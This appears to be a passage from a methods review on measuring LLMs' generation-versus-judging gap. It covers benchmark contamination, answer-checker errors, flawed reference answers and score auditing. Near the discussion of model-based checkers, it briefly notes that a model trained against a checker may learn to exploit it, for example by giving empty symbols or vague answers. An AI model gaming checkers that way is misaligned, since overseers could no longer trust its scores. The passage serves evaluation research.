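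Researchers can test reasoning with questions newer than the models' training data. *LiveBench* (2024) cites evidence that models' scores on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fall sharply on problems published after their training data ends. LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, according to *Position* (2026). This control doesn't work for facts, since a model can't know about an event that happened after its training. New questions may also differ in difficulty from old ones, so if the gap between generating and judging differs between the two sets, contamination isn't necessarily the cause.

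For judging, the age of the questions matters more than the age of the benchmark, because a new judging benchmark can contain old public questions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used benchmarks released no more than a month before the model it trained. That left little time for the benchmarks themselves to leak into training data, but their questions could still have been public earlier.

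Researchers can also rewrite the test questions. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes methods that range from automatic paraphrasing to GSM1k, a set of new problems that people wrote to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, the contaminated models' scores fell to the level of uncontaminated models. Rewording may work less well when a model has seen several versions of the same information. The models that learned invented facts from ten paraphrases could answer questions in a form they had never seen in training.

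Changing the numbers in a question is safer because it changes the answer. The original answer then becomes a useful distractor. If a judge accepts it more often than other equally plausible wrong answers, the judge is probably relying on memory. The generator and the judge must get the same rewritten questions, or the difference in wording becomes another confound.

Contamination detectors are the least reliable of these controls. *K2-Horizon* (2026) searched its training data for runs of eight tokens that also appear in benchmarks, and acknowledges that this misses paraphrases and translations. In its most affected dataset, 0.026% of documents matched, but even a share that small can contain a whole benchmark if the dataset is very large. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used a language model to judge whether a training example would reveal a benchmark answer or only shared the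 benchmark's topic, which can catch overlaps that differ in wording.

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data for test questions. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) checked ten leading models and found that none of the developers had disclosed the training data. For the same reason, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), which tests a model designed for choosing and scoring, could not rule out contamination.

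Other detectors look for signs of exposure in a model's behaviour, such as an unusually high probability for the text of a question or the ability to complete it word for word. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detection and tested three assumptions behind these methods. Detectors based on those assumptions did no better than guessing on data from models' pretraining. A later review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), found no method that was consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

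Different methods can also give very different estimates of contamination for the same test. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a web search flagged 13.8% of MMLU questions as contaminated, while models showed signs of having memorised 72.5%. Removing only the questions flagged by the search could leave many memorised ones in the test, and removing all those that showed signs of memorisation could discard many that were never in the models' training data.

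Detectors that depend on recitation are especially risky when measuring the gap between generating and judging, because they can miss questions whose answers a model recognises but can't produce. Those questions inflate only the judging score. Some detectors ask the model to pick the original wording from several paraphrases, which is closer to judging. But a model can pick correctly by luck, so Fu and colleagues consider this approach suitable for whole datasets rather than single questions. Researchers can still report the gap separately for flagged and unflagged questions. A large difference is a reason to suspect contamination, but similar gaps don't rule it out.

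## Mistakes in marking the generated answers

To calculate a generation score, researchers use an answer checker to mark each answer right or wrong. They usually score the judge against the same marks. If the checker marks a right answer wrong, the generator loses a point for producing it and the judge loses one for accepting it. Marking mistakes can therefore distort both scores, usually by different amounts.

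### From a written answer to a mark

A rule-based checker can go wrong when finding the final answer in the response, putting it into a standard form, or testing whether it is equivalent to the reference answer.

A checker can mark a right answer wrong because it fails to extract the answer from the response. Some checkers look for the answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that the model is prompted to use. Others take the last number in the response. If a model is asked for the factors of 8,639 and writes "The factors are 53 and 163, whose product is 8,639", the first kind finds nothing and the second finds 8,639, so both mark the answer wrong. *Checking the Checkers* reports that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points, and credits the figure to *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open models. In one comparison in *Tulu 3*, Llama 3.2 1B scored 19.1%, 23.9% and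 19.7% on MATH under three evaluation set-ups, though these may also have differed in their prompts.

The checker then normalises the answer by removing differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) found that a checker accepted some expressions on their own but rejected them when a full stop followed.

**Testing equivalence.** *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigonometry problem where the reference answer was π/4 and the model answered 45°. A rule-based checker rejected the answer, although the two angles are equal. A checker that is too loose accepts wrong answers instead. One of Xin's checkers allowed a difference of 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, but when the reference was 10,000 or more, it accepted every such answer it could read, such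 as 10,001 for 10,000.

Even a checker that compares answers with the reference perfectly can give the wrong mark if the reference is wrong or incomplete. If a question asks for a capital city on the Danube and the reference lists only Vienna, the checker will mark Budapest wrong.

### How marking mistakes change both scores

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the checker marks 10% of the right answers wrong but never accepts a wrong one. Of every 100 answers, 80 are right and the checker accepts 72 of them, so the measured generation score is 72%. The checker marks the other 28 wrong, although eight of them (29%) are right. A perfect judge accepts those eight and rejects only 20 of the 28 answers marked wrong, so its measured true negative rate (TNR) is 71%.

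These error rates are realistic. *Checking the Checkers* cites a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on 500 MATH problems and accepted no incorrect ones.

Marking a given share of correct answers as wrong distorts the judging score more when the generator is better, because those answers make up a larger share of its apparent errors. The table shows this effect for a perfect judge scored by balanced accuracy.

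| True accuracy | Measured generation score | Share of "wrong" answers that are right | Judge's apparent TNR | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 13% | 87% | +40 points | +39.5 points |
| 80% | 72% | 29% | 71% | +20 points | +13.7 points |
| 95% | 85.5% | 66% | 34% | +5 points | −18.3 points |

In the last row, a judge that never errs appears to be much worse than the generator.

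Weaker judges lose less. If r is the share of answers marked wrong that are really right, the apparent TNR is

TNR − r × J,

where J is Youden's J. This assumes that the judge treats the missed answers like any other right answers. When true accuracy is 80%, a judge with a J of 0.5 loses 14 points of TNR, or 7 points of balanced accuracy, while the generation score falls by 8. The gap therefore rises by about a point. For a judge that guesses, J is zero and the gap rises by the full 8 points. Missed right answers thus make good judges look worse relative to the generator, and poor judges look better.

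Accepting wrong answers lowers the gap for any judge that does at least as well as guessing. If a model's true accuracy is 60% and the checker accepts 15% of its wrong answers, the generation score rises to 66%. About 9% of the answers marked right are wrong. A perfect judge rejects these, so its measured TPR is 91%, and the gap falls from +40 to +29.5 points.

The effect also depends on which candidates the judge is given. If they are the reference answer and prepared distractors, the checker does not affect the judging score. A checker that misses 10% of the right answers then lowers only the generation score, which makes the gap 8 points too large in the first example.

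Scoring both skills on the same set of answers partly protects the comparison from marking errors. If the checker misses 10% of right answers at random, both scores shrink by a tenth, and a gap of +5 points becomes +4.5. But real misses are not random. Suppose a set contains both π/4 and 45°, and the checker recognises only π/4. A judge that tends to pick the more conventional notation will get credit for finding the only right answer, even though both are right.

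### How often rule-based checkers are wrong

Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 answers to problems from four maths datasets and had GPT-4o label whether each matched the reference answer. GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators (κ of 0.93) on a sample of 1,000 answers that also included general science. They then tested three rule-based checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the stronger models in the study. Recall is the share of correct answers that a checker accepts. The averages below are calculated from the published figures for each dataset.

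| Checker | Average recall, maths | Range across the four maths datasets | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 86% | 78–92% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 86–95% | 58% |
| HuggingFace | 93% | 88–95% | 47% |

*Checking the Checkers* reports that the checkers' recall, the share of right answers they accepted, was 0.86 to 0.93 in maths and 0.35 to 0.58 in general science. Their precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, was at least 99% in maths and 98% in general science. The checkers therefore rarely accepted a wrong answer but missed many right ones, especially when answers took more varied forms.

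Recall was also lower for stronger generators, which Huang and colleagues attribute to complex problems that only those models can solve. This makes the distortion larger than in the earlier table, which assumed the same miss rate at every level of accuracy. Comparing gaps across models can therefore be misleading even if the same checker marks every model's answers.

In *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small DeepSeek model answered each problem in a large maths collection four times, and a rule-based checker rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required box. Two language models compared these answers with the references and agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. The researchers checked 200 of the answers that both models had accepted and confirmed all but one by hand.

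This figure is a share of the model's rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all of them. It corresponds to the 29% in the worked example, not the 10% miss rate. A perfect judge would have an apparent TNR of about 61% on these answers.

Xu and colleagues sorted the wrongful rejections into seven types.

| Type of difference | Reference answer | Equivalent answer |
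|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Form of expression | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of number | 10³ | 1000 |
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Sets and lists | (1,2,3) | (1;2;3) |
| Symbols | P(x) | p(x) |

Differences in language were the most common cause, followed by formatting and notation. Some of the paper's examples depend on how strict the marking should be. For instance, it treats 1.3% as equivalent to 1.27%, which would be wrong if the question asked for two decimal places. Researchers need to decide how to mark such cases in advance and give the checker and the judge the same rule. Otherwise, the judge may lose points for being stricter than the checker.

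Xin measured the checkers without labels. She rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were designed to handle. Two of them were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under the library's default settings, so much of the problem should be easy to fix.

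One checker never rejected a rewrite that it could read, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. Counting those failures as wrong answers would hide that the checker had not compared those rewrites. Xin also warns that models produce some of these rewrites more often than others, so the acceptance rates do not show how much a benchmark score would change.

Checkers for computer code tend to make the opposite mistake. They run a program on a set of tests, and a faulty program can pass if there are too few. According to *Checking the Checkers*, giving the coding benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests lowered models' pass rates by up to 28.9%. Marking mistakes can therefore make the gap between judging and generating look different in maths and code even if the underlying skills do not differ.

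### Answer matching

In answer matching, a language model reads the question, the reference answer and the generated answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. This method can recognise paraphrases that rule-based marking misses. It also lets researchers remove the options from multiple-choice questions, along with any clues they contain.

Chandak and colleagues tested this on answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the hardest MATH problems, measuring agreement with the correct marks by Scott's π. When the models matched the answers against a reference, Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, reached 0.97, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98. When DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers without the reference, its agreement was only 0.72.

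The "correct marks" in this test came from Math-Verify, the rule-based library that Xin examined. A perfect matcher's marks would differ from Math-Verify's whenever Math-Verify rejected an answer equivalent to the reference answer. The figures therefore show that matchers can reproduce a rule-based checker's marks on maths, but not that they are more accurate than such a checker.

Questions answered in words give better evidence. Chandak and colleagues had people mark 800 answers each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, then kept the questions that were specific and had a single right answer. The best matchers, which compare an answer with the reference, agreed with a human marker about as well as another human did. Judges without a reference did worse, and for the strongest of them, more than 80% of the mistakes were wrong answers marked as right. The human markers also compared answers with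 the reference, so this test could not detect mistakes in the references.

Some models are unreliable at matching answers to references. *Checking the Checkers* cites a model-based checker that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on the same 500 MATH problems where the rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers. Lee and colleagues altered the references and found that some models mark by their own knowledge instead of the reference in the prompt. If the model marking the answers is also the judge being tested, it can make the same mistakes in both roles and so look more accurate than it is.

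Combining rules with a model can recover correct answers that the rules reject, without losing much precision. Huang and colleagues checked answers with rules first and sent only the rejected ones to a model. With a small model trained for checking, recall rose from 88–95% for the HuggingFace checker alone to 98% or more on all four maths datasets, while precision stayed at 98% or above.

Model-based checkers can also accept nonsense. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted about 30% of answers consisting of an empty symbol such as "{", while Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4%. This weakness matters most when a model has trained against a similar checker, because the model may have learned to exploit it. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a generator could get past their matchers by giving vague answers or several answers at once.

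### Faults in the reference answers

When strong models answer easy questions, many of their apparent errors may be faults in the benchmark. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) inspected models' errors by hand and found that mislabelled or bad questions caused most of them on most of the original benchmarks it studied, and at least 75% on eight of the 14 benchmarks listed. A low TNR on such a benchmark would be weak evidence about the judge.

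Asking a model to list every acceptable answer is a risky way to complete a reference, because models can be worse at listing answers than at judging them. In one experiment in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, models received 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either judged each word separately or listed all the words that fitted. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing, and smaller models in the family also did worse at listing.

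Those models answered without reasoning first. Letting GPT-5.1 reason raised its listing score from 0.67 to 0.98, almost equal to its judging score. But in that task the model could apply a simple rule to one word at a time. No such rule produces every acceptable paraphrase of an answer, and the study did not test whether reasoning would help a model list them.

Missing answers are also hard to notice in review. In the word task, models flagged lists with a planted wrong entry 30 percentage points more often than correct lists. For lists with a planted omission, the difference was 9 points, which is statistically compatible with zero. In a collection of 43,227 scored items from a working system, omissions outnumbered other mistakes in the answer keys by ten to one, though that count depended on models' judgments.

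An incomplete reference can lower the generation score while barely affecting the judging score. In another experiment, models listed words with a given meaning, and their answers were marked against WordNet, a dictionary database that lacks some synonyms. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model found 23% of the words WordNet listed and the 72-billion-parameter model found 58%, but the share of suggestions that matched WordNet's list fell from 15% to 13%. The larger model may have suggested more valid synonyms that WordNet lacked. The judging test seldom included such words because its right answers came from WordNet. The paper acknowledges that this could inflate the gap between the two scores and relies on its other experiments for the comparison.

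Even when the reference answer is correct, a label based on it can be wrong for a judge that reads the whole solution. *ProcessBench* (2024) collected solutions whose final answers were right and had people check the steps. The share with a faulty step was 3.5% for GSM8K's school problems, 18.8% for MATH and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. If the labels depended only on the final answer, a judge that rejected exactly the faulty solutions would have a TPR of only 48% on the Omni-MATH sample. Researchers should therefore ask the judge about the final answer alone, or label the reasoning separately.

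### Auditing and correcting the marks

The main control is to mark a random sample of the rejected answers by hand, along with a sample of the accepted ones. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) did this for programs that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to check counterexamples to mathematical statements. One of the paper's authors judged the samples independently and agreed with the programs on 99 of 101 accepted answers and 74 of 76 rejected ones.

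The audit gives two shares that researchers can use to correct the generation score. If the checker accepts a share A of all answers, a share a of the accepted answers are right, and a share r of the rejected ones are right, then

true accuracy = A × a + (1 − A) × r.

In the worked example, this is 0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 0.286, or 80%. If researchers know the checker's error rates instead, they can rearrange a formula in *Checking the Checkers*:

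true accuracy = (measured accuracy − f) / (1 − f − m),

where f is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and m is the share of right answers that it misses. This also gives 0.72 / 0.90 = 80%. The second formula needs error rates from the same model and questions, because a checker's recall changes with both.

Correcting the judging score takes more work than correcting the generation score. Suppose an audit of 100 rejected answers finds that 29 are right. The 95% confidence interval for that share is roughly 20% to 38%, which puts the generation score between about 78% and 83%. But using the same interval to correct the perfect judge's apparent TNR of 71% gives a range from 89% to more than 100%. Scoring the judge directly on the answers that people have marked works better, as does having a matcher re-mark all the rejected answers and then auditing a sample of its marks.

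Auditors should not see the judge's verdicts, and they should recheck answers on which the judge and the checker agree as well as those on which they disagree. Rechecking only the disagreements would correct the marking mistakes that hurt the judge but keep those that helped it, so its score would come out too high. Auditors also need to work out or look up the right answer independently, since comparing answers with the reference would repeat any mistake in it.

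Researchers can catch some faults before the audit by running known right answers through the checker, including harmless rewrites like Xin's. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* applied a similar test to model-written sets of code tests, and discarded every set that rejected a program known to be correct. Only 5–39% of the sets passed, but those rejected about 5% or less of other correct programs, down from 58–92% before the filtering. Xin also recommends reporting the checker's name, version and extraction settings, so that others can tell whether two scores came from the same marking rules.
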